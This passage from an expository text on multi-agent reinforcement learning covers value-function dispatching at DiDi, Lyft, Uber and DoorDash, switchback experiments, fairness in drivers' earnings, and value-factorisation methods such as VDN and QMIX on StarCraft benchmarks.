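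Early in training, most of the weight was on each cell's own fares. It then shifted to neighbouring cells and later to more distant ones. A graph network also passes information between cells according to how many trips connect them, so each cell's estimate can reflect conditions elsewhere, information that DiDi's mean-driver value lacked.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods in a simulator with data from three cities. The scores are total fares, scaled so that random dispatching equals 100.

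| Method | Haikou | Chengdu | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1D3 | 119.7 | 106.8 | 104.8 |
| RLW | 120.6 | 107.2 | 105.1 |
| CoopRide | 124.7 | 108.0 | 111.0 |
| CoopRide, every cell trained on the city's total | 120.5 | 105.9 | 106.8 |
| CoopRide without the graph network | 96.8 | 90.3 | 89.8 |

CoopRide also served more passengers, finding a driver for 69.8% of requests in Chengdu compared with 62.1% for RLW. The version in the fourth row replaces the learned mixture with a team reward and loses most of the advantage. In Haikou and Chengdu, it earned slightly less than RLW. This fits the evidence from the bar problem that a reward for the whole system gives each agent a noisy signal. Removing the graph network hurt performance much more, making it worse than random dispatching.

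The simulator may have put V1D3 and RLW at a disadvantage. It assigns orders every ten minutes, while DiDi's system does so every two seconds, so methods that depend on frequent updates have far fewer chances to react to crowding. The simulations also had only 1,000 to 2,000 drivers, and CoopRide has no live results.

### Dispatching without a value function

Zhao and Li (2025), by contrast, remove the value estimate altogether in *One Step is Enough*. They study ride-pooling, in which one car carries several passengers with different destinations. They argue that value estimates for a large fleet are unreliable, and that identical drivers should earn about the same in the long run wherever they are now.

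The advantage of a driver's action is r + γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose all drivers have the same value V̄ now and the same value V̄′ at the next step. Averaged over the fleet, V̄ = r̄ + γV̄′, where r̄ is the average reward. Substituting this gives

r + γV̄′ − (r̄ + γV̄′) = r − r̄

The future values cancel, so training needs only the difference between a driver's immediate reward and the fleet's average. Zhao and Li divide this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards and add a penalty when drivers' total earnings diverge. All drivers share one policy network, whose probabilities serve as the scores in a matching problem that the central optimiser still solves.

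The assumption rules out differences in value between zones, which DiDi's value function measures. In the earlier example, the driver could take a fare of 9 to a zone worth 15 or a fare of 12 to a zone worth 5. Assuming that all zones have the same value makes the fare of 12 look better, but taking it gives the driver a total of 17 instead of 24.

Whether this matters depends on how much prospects vary across the area and how long the differences last. Zhao and Li tested the method in a simulation of Manhattan that covered only 30 minutes and used 1,000 cars that each held three passengers. They trained it on 3,726 orders and tested it on other periods of the same day. The scores are total rewards, which also account for delays and payments to drivers.

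| Orders in the test | One-step method | Best of five other learning methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2,850 | 11,468 | 11,044 |
| 3,114 | 13,046 | 12,787 |
| 3,577 | 13,772 | 13,263 |
| 3,910 | 13,430 | 13,610 |

The one-step method did best in the three quieter periods. In the busiest, it did worse than two methods whose value estimates include information about neighbouring vehicles. Zhao and Li think this suggests that such information helps when demand is high. They did not test V1D3 or RLW, so the results do not show whether DiDi needs its value function. A half-hour simulation also leaves little time for a driver to be hurt by ending up in a bad location.

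Zhao and Li also tried a central critic for the whole fleet, but it failed to converge with so many vehicles. They limit their own method to interchangeable agents and exclude tasks in which some agents must give up reward for the good of the team.

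## Live experiments at Lyft, Uber and DoorDash

The ride-hailing companies Lyft and Uber also match drivers with passengers using one value function for all drivers. DoorDash, which delivers meals, trains one value function for all the stores on its platform. All three companies tested their systems in live markets against dispatching methods that their engineers had refined for years.

### Lyft updates its values every few seconds

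Lyft began its project in early 2020, when the pandemic upset the balance between drivers and passengers. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) explains why sending the closest driver works badly when few are free. The closest driver may be far away, and a long pickup keeps that driver busy without a passenger. This leaves fewer drivers for the next request, so pickups get even longer.

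The new system estimates how much a free driver at a given place and time will earn before logging off. Suppose two drivers start in Oakland at 7 am. One takes many trips and earns $300 that day, while the other takes fewer trips or stops early and earns $150. The value of being in Oakland at 7 am is the average, $225. This value covers total earnings rather than an hourly rate, so it includes the chance that a driver goes home early.

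Lyft matches drivers and riders every few seconds, using much the same formula as DiDi. Like DiDi's V1D3, it then updates the values from every match and idle interval, but it does not blend in a second function trained on historical trips.

A separate table entry for every place, time and type of vehicle would leave many entries with hardly any data. Lyft instead adds up the values of overlapping factors:

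V(s) ≈ Σₖ wₛ(k) v(k)

Here v(k) is the learned value of factor k, such as a map cell, a time of day, a vehicle type or a combination of these. The weight wₛ(k) is fixed in advance and depends on how relevant the factor is to the driver's state s. A map cell's weight is inversely proportional to the driver's distance from the cell's centre.

Suppose a driver is 1 km from the centre of a cell with a value of 20 and 3 km from the centre of another with a value of 12. If the weights sum to 1, they are 0.75 and 0.25, and the estimate is 18. With a TD error of −2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the standard update for a weighted sum lowers the nearer cell's value by 0.15 and the other's by 0.05. One driver's wait therefore changes the estimates for nearby drivers too. Azagirre and colleagues decided against a neural network because it was not transparent enough for such a critical part of the service.

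The score for a match also takes cancellations into account:

score = r + (1 − p) [γᵈ V(destination) − V(current position)]

where r is the expected fare, d is the length of the trip and p is the probability of a cancellation. Apart from discounting, this has the same effect as the cancellation weighting in DiDi's RLW. For the earlier trip with a fare of 10, a 20% chance of cancellation lowers the score from 14 to 11.2.

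Values in Miami show how the system adapts. At the start of New Year's week, they were similar to the previous week's. They rose on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and the two weeks' values converged again over the last two days.

### Why an ordinary A/B test misleads

Internet companies usually test a change by giving it to a random half of their users and comparing the two halves. This A/B test assumes that treating one user does not affect the others. Bright, Delarue and Lobel point out in *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (2022) that marketplaces violate this assumption, which biases the result.

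For example, suppose 100 riders request a trip, 80 drivers are free, and a new method does nothing except serve its own riders first. If Lyft applied it to half of the riders, all 50 of them would get a driver, leaving 30 drivers for the other 50. The test would show completed requests rising from 60% to 100%. But if Lyft used the method for everyone, 80 riders would get a driver, the same number as without it.

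The bias can also hide a real improvement. If the new method moves drivers to where riders will soon need them, riders in the control group benefit too, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

Bright and colleagues propose keeping the A/B test but correcting its measurements with *shadow prices*. A shadow price is the value of one more unit of a scarce resource. In the example, one more driver would allow one more trip, so the value of a driver is subtracted from the value of each trip. Each trip then has a net value of zero in both groups, and the apparent gain disappears.

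### Switching a whole market on and off

Lyft used a *switchback experiment*, which applies one method to all drivers and riders in a market for a period and then changes to the other. The experiment therefore compares periods instead of people. DoorDash's dispatch team was already using such tests when Kastelman and Ramesh (2018) described them.

Periods differ too, since Friday evening is busier than Tuesday morning. In the simplified design that Azagirre and colleagues describe, a random draw decides the method for one hour, the next hour gets the other method, and the second week reverses the first. The schedule for one region might begin like this:

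| Monday | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12–1 am | Old (random) | New |
| 1–2 am | New | Old |
| 2–3 am | Old (random) | New |
| 3–4 am | New | Old |

Each method thus covered every hour of the week once. Lyft randomized each region separately, so a national event would not coincide with the same method everywhere.

The remaining problem is the *carryover effect*, a treatment's continuing influence on the market. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) shows that the best experimental design depends on how long this influence lasts. After Lyft switched on the new method, most measures took two to three hours to settle. The system may learn that downtown needs drivers, but it can send them there only when passengers want to go that way.

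Suppose a new method eventually adds 6 trips an hour. The gain grows by 2 for each hour the method is on, up to 6, and shrinks by 2 for each hour it is off. If the market switches between the old and new methods every hour, the gain rises from 0 to 2 and then falls back to 0. It averages 1 under both methods, so the experiment finds no difference. With six-hour periods, analysts can discard the first three hours after each switch and measure the full gain of 6.

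Lyft discarded data from just before and just after each switch. It also needed periods longer than four hours, which was unusual for the company. A week has 168 one-hour periods but fewer than 42 periods longer than four hours, so each test took much longer to produce a reliable result. If DiDi's markets settle as slowly as Lyft's, they were still adjusting for most of each three-hour period in DiDi's tests, and the tests may have understated the gains.

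Other experiments in the same market are another source of error, according to *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024). A matching system that keeps learning makes this problem worse. In Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023), Sébastien Martin, who worked on Lyft's system, gives the example of a pricing team that wants everything except the price to stay constant during its test. But the matching algorithm adjusts to the new prices.

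Switchbacks are also poorly suited to measuring slow changes in behaviour, because couriers cannot get used to a new system that disappears after a few hours. *Balancing Network Effects, Learning Effects, and Power in Experiments* (Feng and Bauman, 2022) describes the conflict at DoorDash between limiting interference, capturing how couriers adapt and detecting small effects.

### What Lyft gained

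Lyft ran the final experiment for a month in all its regions. The share of requests for which it could not find a driver fell by 13%, and the share that riders cancelled fell by 3%. These are relative changes, so if 5% of requests had previously gone without a driver, a 13% fall would bring that to 4.35%. The share of completed trips with a five-star rating rose by 1%.

Using its own models, Lyft estimated that the change would add over $30 million a year in revenue from millions of additional trips. That figure is less direct than the others because Lyft projected it from a month of alternating periods to a whole year. Azagirre and colleagues give no margins of error for any of the results.

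Lyft introduced the system everywhere in late 2021. An early version had made poor matches in a significant number of cases because it did not account for some complications of the real service. For example, Lyft can match a driver before the previous passenger has got out, or reassign a driver to another rider after making a match.

### Uber retrains a neural network every week

Uber was more cautious about learning in real time. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* (2025) explains that the company's decisions affect where people go, which makes stability a priority. Uber therefore trains a neural network offline and replaces it every week. Like CVNet at DiDi, the network estimates a driver's value from the place, time and other information, and the matching algorithm favours trips that end in high-value states.

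The training data include the time drivers spend waiting, with a reward of zero. Without these waits, the value function could overvalue a suburb where one driver in ten gets an expensive trip and the other nine wait a long time. Including them lowers the value of the suburb and of trips that lead there.

Uber also adds a term to the training loss that makes the network represent two places more similarly the closer they are on the map. This helps the network estimate values where data are sparse.

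To check the network's predictions, Uber compares them with the average earnings of drivers who started from similar places and times. If the predictions get worse, the matching system automatically uses them less often. Lyft's values react faster to an unexpected event, but Uber's system has a fallback for when its weekly model is wrong.

In a series of switchback experiments, driver earnings rose by 0.52% and rider cancellations fell by 2.2%. Uber now uses the system in more than 400 cities and also applies the values to autonomous vehicles, including to decide where to send empty ones. The results do not show whether Uber's design is better than Lyft's, because each company compared its new system with its own previous one.

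Uber names delayed feedback as a major remaining challenge, since the full effect of a match may appear only hours later. The value of the destination is used to approximate those later effects, but a weekly model may estimate it from conditions that no longer hold. Uber is therefore exploring TD learning in real time, which Lyft already uses.

### DoorDash lets its stores share one network

DoorDash faces another kind of delay, because it cannot judge a dispatching decision until the food arrives. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes a system whose agents are stores instead of couriers. An existing optimiser still assigns the couriers. The learned policy only adjusts how much weight the optimiser gives to fast delivery compared with efficient use of couriers.

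About every 20 seconds, each store multiplies the usual speed weight by 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2. A low multiplier makes the optimiser more likely to *batch* orders, so that one courier carries several, while a high one makes it more likely to send separate couriers. With a multiplier of 1, the system works as it did before, so even a bad policy can do only limited damage.

All stores share one Q-network, trained on their pooled experience. Its inputs are the number of outstanding deliveries, the typical time couriers wait at the store and a measure of how scarce couriers are nearby. It has two hidden layers of 16 units and five outputs, one for each multiplier, for about 420 parameters. Each store uses only its own three inputs to pick the multiplier with the highest value.

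Stores in the same region also share a reward. They draw on the same couriers, so a decision that helps one store can delay a neighbour's orders. Each estimate starts from one store's situation but predicts a result that depends on the other stores, as with the four elevator cars that used one network.

The reward is the negative of an average over the region's deliveries:

r = −average of (α × delivery time + β × excess courier time)

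Delivery time is the time from the order to the drop-off. Excess courier time is the time from when the courier accepts the order to the drop-off, minus the time a direct trip from store to customer would take. Suppose a customer orders at 6:00, a courier accepts at 6:05 and the food arrives at 6:35. If the direct trip takes 20 minutes, the delivery time is 35 minutes and the excess courier time is 10 minutes.

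An average order takes about 33 minutes to arrive, long enough for nearly 100 more dispatching rounds. DoorDash therefore records each decision and adds the reward once the deliveries linked to that round are complete. This matches the reward to the right round, but does not separate one store's effect from its neighbours'. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the regional reward makes credit assignment noisy.

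The training data came from two periods of about two days, each using roughly 20 of 4,000 regions at once. In the first period, stores' multipliers were set at random. In the second, an early version of the policy set them half the time. The two periods produced about 3.5 million transitions.

A network that learns from a fixed dataset can overestimate actions that appear rarely in it, and no new experience corrects the mistake. The training uses two safeguards. *Double Q-learning* has one network choose the best next action and an older copy estimate its value, which makes it less likely that the system selects an estimate because it is too high and then trusts it. The other safeguard is a *conservative* penalty:

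log Σ_b e^(Q(s, b)) − Q(s, a)

where a is the action in the data and the sum runs over all five multipliers. If all five have a value of 0, the penalty is log 5 = 1.61. If one of the other four rises to 3, the penalty becomes 3.18. A high estimate for another action therefore needs enough support from the recorded rewards to outweigh the penalty.

DoorDash tested the policy for two weeks in about 4,000 regions. Every two hours, a random draw assigned about half of them to the new system. The changes in the table are statistically adjusted to reduce noise.

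| Measure | Old system, all day | Change, all day | Change, dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier's active time per delivery | 1,163 s | −1.26 s | −1.29 s |
| Courier's wait at the store | 277 s | −0.86 s | −1.03 s |
| Batched deliveries | 47.5% | +0.50 points | +0.60 points |
| Time from order to delivery | 1,956 s | +0.97 s* | +0.87 s* |
| Deliveries 20 minutes late | 2.09% | −0.012 points* | −0.037 points |

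*Not statistically significant.

The experiment was large enough to detect very small effects. A courier saves about 25 seconds of active time over 20 deliveries. That saving can still be worthwhile across DoorDash's whole network, particularly as the system batched more orders without a clear increase in delivery times.

### Average gains and individual losses

A higher average does not mean that every driver earns more. If the two Oakland drivers went from $300 and $150 to $330 and $130, the value of starting there would rise from $225 to $230, even though one driver would earn $20 less. A value function based on place and time also does not account for what a driver has already earned that day.

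None of the three companies' accounts breaks down the results by driver or courier. Uber reports only average earnings. Lyft's results table covers availability, cancellations, ratings and revenue, but not driver earnings. Azagirre and colleagues write that drivers had more opportunities to earn, and Kellogg Insight reports a corresponding increase in their earnings. The published figures cannot rule out losses for some drivers, although Martin says in Kellogg Insight that Lyft's system has "literally no downside".

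DoorDash measured couriers' time but did not report their pay, so it is unclear whether couriers benefited from the time saved. Wu and colleagues recommend monitoring workload and differences between regions when such a system is in use.

A switchback makes effects on individual drivers harder to measure, because the same driver works under both methods, often on the same day. The company can compare a driver's hourly earnings under each method, but it can't measure what the driver would have earned in a month under only one. It could still compare effects across groups of drivers. For example, *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* found that a change in Lyft's earnings policy helped drivers more if they had previously earned less.

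### Pay records from Uber drivers

Evidence about individual drivers comes mainly from studies of pay, which companies can change without changing the matching. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK who had obtained their own data, comparing the year before Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023 with the year after. Under dynamic pricing, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip.

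Of the 114 drivers with records throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average fell from £18.52 to £17.07, counting time spent waiting for trips. The two groups had earned similar amounts before.

The way Uber and its drivers divided fares also changed, though the averages didn't show it. Uber's mean share stayed at 25%, but its median share rose to 29%. On some trips Uber took more than half of the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

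Uber rejected the study (TaxiPoint, *Uber rejects University of Oxford study*, 2025). The drivers were volunteers and may have been more dissatisfied than most. Binns and colleagues also say they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers.

Kala (2025) used the staggered introduction of Uber's algorithmic pay to estimate its causal effect. Earnings per trip fell and inequality between drivers rose, but passengers paid less and drivers waited less between trips. Binns and colleagues had instead found longer waits. Kala found larger losses among drivers who rejected fewer offers, which is consistent with an algorithm that learns how little each driver will accept. Neither study tested the value function that Uber uses for matching.

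### What matching alone does to unequal incomes

Simulations can isolate the effect of matching by keeping fares and drivers' working hours the same. *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality* (2019) found that the matching algorithm alone can make drivers' incomes diverge. Giving priority to drivers with low incomes narrowed the gap without reducing average income, and sometimes raised the average by spreading drivers better across the city. Income differences over a few days may eventually even out, but unpredictable income can still push drivers into unsafe amounts of overtime.

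Sun, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Long-Term Efficiency and Fairness in Ride-Hailing*, simulated 500 drivers with order data from three cities. They measured the average income of all drivers and of the worst-off tenth. Each cell in the table gives these two averages, in that order, for four hours in the morning. The averages per driver were calculated from the reported totals.

| Method | Haikou | Chengdu | New York |
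|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fares now | 445 / 50 | 126 / 31 | 208 / 6 |
| CVNet | 455 / 48 | 122 / 74 | 269 / 30 |
| LAF | 468 / 76 | 127 / 98 | 300 / 92 |
| JDRL, trained for total income | 487 / 102 | 134 / 101 | 331 / 103 |
| JDRL, trained for the worst-off driver | 483 / 131 | 134 / 105 | 327 / 130 |

CVNet's shared value function usually raised the income of the worst-off tenth of drivers, although it was not designed to. Across the three cities and three times of day, their income was higher in eight of nine cases than under matching for the highest immediate fares. The exception was the morning in Haikou, where the average rose but their income fell slightly, by less than the variation between runs. Matching for the highest immediate fares is a weak baseline, however, because it ignores where trips end.

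LAF also uses a learned value function but removes matches it classifies as unfair. It produced a higher total income than CVNet and better results for the worst-off tenth of drivers in all nine cases. JDRL, Sun and colleagues' own method, gives each driver a policy that depends on the driver's income so far and the incomes of nearby drivers. In Haikou, training JDRL to raise the worst-off driver's income instead of total income increased the bottom tenth's income by 28% and reduced total income by less than 1%. The simulated drivers all work the whole period, so the results do not cover inequality between people who work different hours.

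A company with a central optimiser may not need to retrain its value function to make matching fairer. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, adjust the learned values just before the matching step. In its simplest form, without a further correction for what other drivers could gain, the new score is

(1 − β) Q + β ΔF

where Q is the learned value of the trip and ΔF is how much fairer incomes would become if this driver's total rose by Q. The designer chooses β, the weight on fairness.

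Suppose A has earned 100 and B has earned 60, and fairness is the negative of the variance in their earnings. A trip is worth 22 to A and 20 to B, so an ordinary optimiser gives it to A. That would raise the variance from 400 to 961, while giving it to B would lower it to 100. With β = 0.01, A's score is 0.99 × 22 − 5.61 = 16.2 and B's is 0.99 × 20 + 3 = 22.8, so B gets the trip.

Kumar and Yeoh simulated 1,000 vehicles in Manhattan and measured fairness by the variance in the number of trips per driver. Their method balanced fairness and the number of requests served better than an earlier method designed for ride-hailing. When they gave fairness a high weight, one version of the earlier method made drivers' results more unequal than making no adjustment did.

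In *RideSkill*'s simulations, an extra fairness rule reduced inequality when idle vehicles stayed where they were, but had less effect when the system sent them to busy areas. Drivers of idle vehicles tend to have low incomes, so repositioning already helps the drivers who are behind.

Companies can also leave the matching unchanged and redistribute the income. Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021), in *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, let drivers keep a fixed fraction of their earnings and put the rest into a common pool. If drivers kept nothing, they could free-ride on others' work, as in the predator example. Raman and colleagues found that, for some fractions, most drivers earned close to their Shapley value and still had a reason to take valuable trips.

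## Splitting a team's value among its members in StarCraft

DiDi, Lyft and Uber can use a central optimiser to coordinate their drivers because the drivers stay in contact with the company. In a set of combat tasks based on the computer game StarCraft II, no dispatcher assigns actions during the fight, and each unit has to act on what it can see. Training can still be centralised, so the algorithm can learn one value for the whole team, provided that the units can later act on it separately.

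### The combat tasks

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark that covers only the fighting. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy.

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe the rules in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A unit sees everything within a radius of nine and can shoot at enemies within a radius of six. It can move in four directions, stop or attack a particular enemy, and medical units heal instead of attacking. A unit cannot tell whether a teammate it can't see is far away or dead. All units receive the same reward, which depends on the damage they deal, the enemies they kill and whether they win. During training, the algorithm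 also has access to the position and health of every unit on the map.

SMAC has 14 scenarios. In some, the two armies are identical, and in others the enemy has extra units. A third type requires a particular trick. *SMACv2* (2022), a later version of the benchmark, gives two examples. In one, three ranged units must keep retreating from five stronger close-combat units while shooting at them. In the other, six units must block a narrow corridor to avoid being surrounded by 24 enemies.

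### When separate choices match the best joint choice

In the largest scenario, 27 marines fight 30. Each marine has up to 36 actions, so the team has up to about 10⁴² joint actions. An algorithm cannot search them all at every training step, and the marines could not do so in battle because none of them sees the whole field.

Both problems disappear if the joint value has a suitable form. Let hᵢ be unit i's history of observations and actions, and let Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) be a value that the unit can calculate alone. The joint value is Q_tot. The requirement is that

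the joint action with the highest Q_tot = (the action with the highest Q₁, …, the action with the highest Qₙ)

Amato calls this the Individual-Global-Max (IGM) principle, a name from the paper that introduced QTRAN, a method described below. If it holds, the team takes its best joint action when each unit picks its own best action. The marines then compare 27 × 36 = 972 numbers instead of 10⁴².

The principle concerns only which action is best, so each unit's values just have to rank its actions correctly. They do not have to predict anyone's return, and strictly speaking they are not value functions.

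### VDN adds the units' values

The simplest form that meets the condition is a sum. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, proposed

Q_tot = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

VDN trains the sum of the units' values on the team reward with ordinary Q-learning, and no unit receives a reward of its own. The TD error of the sum updates all the units' networks at once. Each unit maximizes its part of the sum by choosing its own highest-valued action.

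Splitting the team's value helps with credit assignment. Suppose two agents fetch objects in a maze and one is about to deliver its object. If that agent's value already predicts the reward, the TD error is small and the other agent's value hardly changes. An independent learner trained on the team reward would credit its own last move with a delivery it may not have seen.

### QMIX lets the mixture depend on the situation

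A sum is more restrictive than it needs to be. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replaced it with a function f that can change with the state s:

Q_tot = f_s(Q₁, …, Qₙ), with ∂f_s/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every unit i

The condition on the right makes the function *monotonic*: the team's value never falls when one unit's value rises. This is enough because, in any joint action, switching one unit to the action it values most cannot lower Q_tot. After every unit has switched in turn, the resulting combination is at least as good as the original.

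A small *mixing network* calculates f_s. Its weights cannot be negative, which keeps f_s monotonic. Other networks generate these weights from the full state, much as HyperMARL generates an agent's parameters from its identity. The state can raise or lower the total freely, since this does not affect which action a unit prefers.

A training step in the StarCraft experiments works as follows. The algorithm draws 32 battles from the 5,000 most recent ones. At each moment of a battle, every unit's network calculates the value of the action the unit took, and the mixer combines these values. Suppose two marines' values are 2 and 3, and the mixer simply multiplies them by 0.5 and 2 and adds 1. The joint value is then

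Q_tot = 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 8

Next, each unit picks its best action for the following moment, and older copies of the networks calculate the joint value of those actions. If that value is 9, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.91 and the TD error is 1.91. The algorithm then adjusts all the networks to reduce the squared error. Because of the weights, the error pushes the second marine's value up four times as hard as the first's, whereas VDN would push both equally.

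After training, the units no longer need the mixer. In these experiments they all use one value network, trained on the experience of all units, with the unit's number as an extra input. The network is therefore a shared value function that forms part of a joint value.

### Both methods on the couriers' table

The two couriers, who earn 16 together if they split up, are a hard case for both methods. If they have tried all four combinations equally often, the sum with the least squared error is the one from the discussion of COSAC. It assigns 14 to both couriers going to X and only 12 to splitting up, so VDN sends both to X.

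In a single-step game with random exploration, VDN's sum of individual agent values always ranks an agent's actions by their average team reward. An independent learner that receives the team reward ranks them the same way. VDN can make learning less noisy, but it does not improve coordination here.

A monotonic mixer cannot represent the table either. A should go to whichever zone B is not in, but A's own values give only one ranking of the two zones, and a monotonic mixer has to keep that ranking wherever B is. The closest monotonic fit gives 14 to both splits and to two couriers at X, and 6 to two couriers at Y. This fit requires each courier's own values to favour X, so both drive there.

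Training does not weight all combinations equally, however. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, point out that a joint action counts in proportion to how often the agents took it. Suppose A now usually goes to X and B to Y, and each tries the other zone one time in ten. The closest fits change as follows:

| | True value | Sum, equal data | Monotonic, equal data | Sum, uneven data | Monotonic, uneven data |
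|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at X | 10 | 14 | 14 | 11.4 | 10 |
| A at X, B at Y | 16 | 12 | 14 | 15.8 | 16 |
| A at Y, B at X | 16 | 12 | 14 | 3.0 | 7 |
| Both at Y | 6 | 10 | 6 | 7.4 | 7 |

Both methods now choose the split that the couriers already favour. They badly underestimate the value of the opposite split, but this does no harm because the couriers need only one good plan.

The first imbalance has to arise by chance, as it did for the independent couriers. Once one courier switches zones while the other stays, the data reinforce the split. As before, this requires separate networks or an agent number.

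### The climbing game

Uneven exploration can also lead a team away from its best result. Claus and Boutilier's climbing game has two players who choose a row and a column and receive the same payoff:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Column average | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

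The highest payoff is 11, but a player who tries for it with a random partner loses 30 a third of the time. Row 3 and column 3 have the highest averages, so players who learn from random play settle on the safe payoff of 5. The sum of individual values that best fits the table predicts 8.8 for row 3 and column 3, and −9.2 for the combination that pays 11.

The closest monotonic fit does not give the payoff of 11 the highest value either. That would require row 1 and column 1 to have the highest values whatever the partner chose. The two payoffs of −30 would then need values at least as high as that of the 7 beside them, which would cause large errors.

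From a payoff of 5, the players can improve step by step. If the column player has settled on column 3, the row player can switch to row 2 for a payoff of 6. The column player can then switch to column 2 for a payoff of 7. Even the first step requires the column player to experiment less than 8% of the time, because otherwise the occasional −30 outweighs the gain. At 7 the players are stuck, because reaching 11 would require both to switch at once, and if either switched alone, the team would get −30.

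Sunehag and colleagues expected VDN to ease the coordination problem that Claus and Boutilier had described, because VDN trains the agents centrally. Central training with a sum does not help in this game, because the sum averages over the partner's actions as an independent learner does.

### VDN and QMIX in early experiments

The original experiments by Sunehag and colleagues tested other difficulties, mainly limited vision and credit assignment, in seven two-player grid-world tasks. In one, the players fetched objects through narrow corridors, and the team earned 3 points for each pickup and 5 for each delivery. VDN did much better than independent learners or a single controller that chose both players' actions.

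The single controller often left one player idle. Once one player has learned something useful, the other player's exploration mostly interferes, so the controller learns to keep the other player still. VDN without shared weights had the same problem in the fetching task with one corridor. Sharing the weights and adding each player's role to the network's input solved it.

The learned values also separated the players' contributions. In the fetching task, a player's value rose just before its own delivery, although the environment never indicated who had earned the reward. Sharing weights worked less well in a task where one player's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

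Rashid and colleagues showed in 2018 that an inaccurate joint value can lower a team's reward even when it ranks the current actions correctly. In their two-step game, the first player chooses between two reward tables. Every entry in the first table is 7. The second gives 8 if both players choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. VDN, which sums the players' individual values, correctly ranked the joint choice of B highest in the second table but valued it at only 6.5, so it chose the first table and earned 7. QMIX learned the correct value and earned 8.

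In the same paper, QMIX performed best on six StarCraft maps, particularly when the armies had different kinds of units. It learned to have close-combat units block the enemy while ranged units fired from a safe distance. On two of the mixed maps, VDN did worse than a hand-written rule of attacking the nearest enemy.

The 2020 article covers all 14 SMAC scenarios. The table shows the median percentage of battles won across five training runs for a selection of them. The last row is the average of the reported medians for all 14 scenarios.

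| Scenario | Independent learners | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots against the same | 75 | 97 | 99 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against the same | 10 | 84 | 97 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 34 | 97 | 97 |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 45 | 91 | 87 |
| 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings against the same | 99 | 94 | 85 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 0 | 1 | 69 |
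| 6 Zealots in a corridor against 24 Zerglings | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of all 14 scenarios | 31 | 53 | 65 |

QMIX had the highest average, but much of its lead over VDN came from a few difficult scenarios. In the battle with Zerglings and Banelings, independent learners did best.

Rashid and colleagues also removed parts of QMIX in three scenarios to find the source of its advantage. Information about the full state was important, but VDN with this information still did worse than QMIX. The mixing functions QMIX learned were almost linear most of the time, so they were close to weighted sums. A two-layer mixer limited to weighted sums performed nearly as well as the full version, but a single-layer one did worse in two of the three scenarios. Rashid and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra layer making training easier.

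The StarCraft results are therefore good evidence for a flexible weighted sum that takes the state into account. They are weaker evidence for the wider range of functions that QMIX can represent, and they do not show that QMIX can solve games like the couriers'.

### Weighted QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX

Several later methods try to remove the restrictions of a monotonic mixer. *Weighted QMIX* keeps the mixer but changes which errors matter. For the final policy, the value of a bad joint action can be wrong as long as it stays below that of the best one. The training loss therefore becomes

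Σ w (target − Q_tot)²

In the optimistic version, w is 1 when the mixer's estimate is below the target and a smaller number α when it is above. This gives more weight to joint actions whose value the mixer may be underestimating. The targets come from a second network that estimates the joint value without the monotonic restriction.

Rashid and colleagues prove that with a small enough α, the true best joint action gets the highest value in a table covering every joint action. This guarantee can fail when there are ties. On the couriers' table, the closest weighted fit gives nearly 16 to both splits and to two couriers at X. Each courier's own values are still highest for X, so they meet there.

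Weighted QMIX solved a predator-prey task that ordinary QMIX could not solve, and in StarCraft its results depended less on how much the units explored. It needs a second large network and has another setting to tune. Amato notes that the proof does not extend to agents with partial views or to neural networks, and that researchers use the method less than QPLEX or MAPPO, which has a central critic.

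QTRAN learns an unrestricted joint value alongside a sum of the agents' values. The sum plus an offset must equal the joint value for the joint action the agents would choose, and must be at least the joint value for every other joint action.

The climbing game shows how much freedom this gives. If each player values its first action at 0 and the other two at −2, and the offset is 11, then the sum plus the offset is 11 when both choose their first action, 9 when one does and 7 when neither does. None of these totals is below the true payoff for the same actions, so the condition holds and the players choose the actions with the payoff of 11. A sum that had to match every payoff closely could not lead them to this choice.

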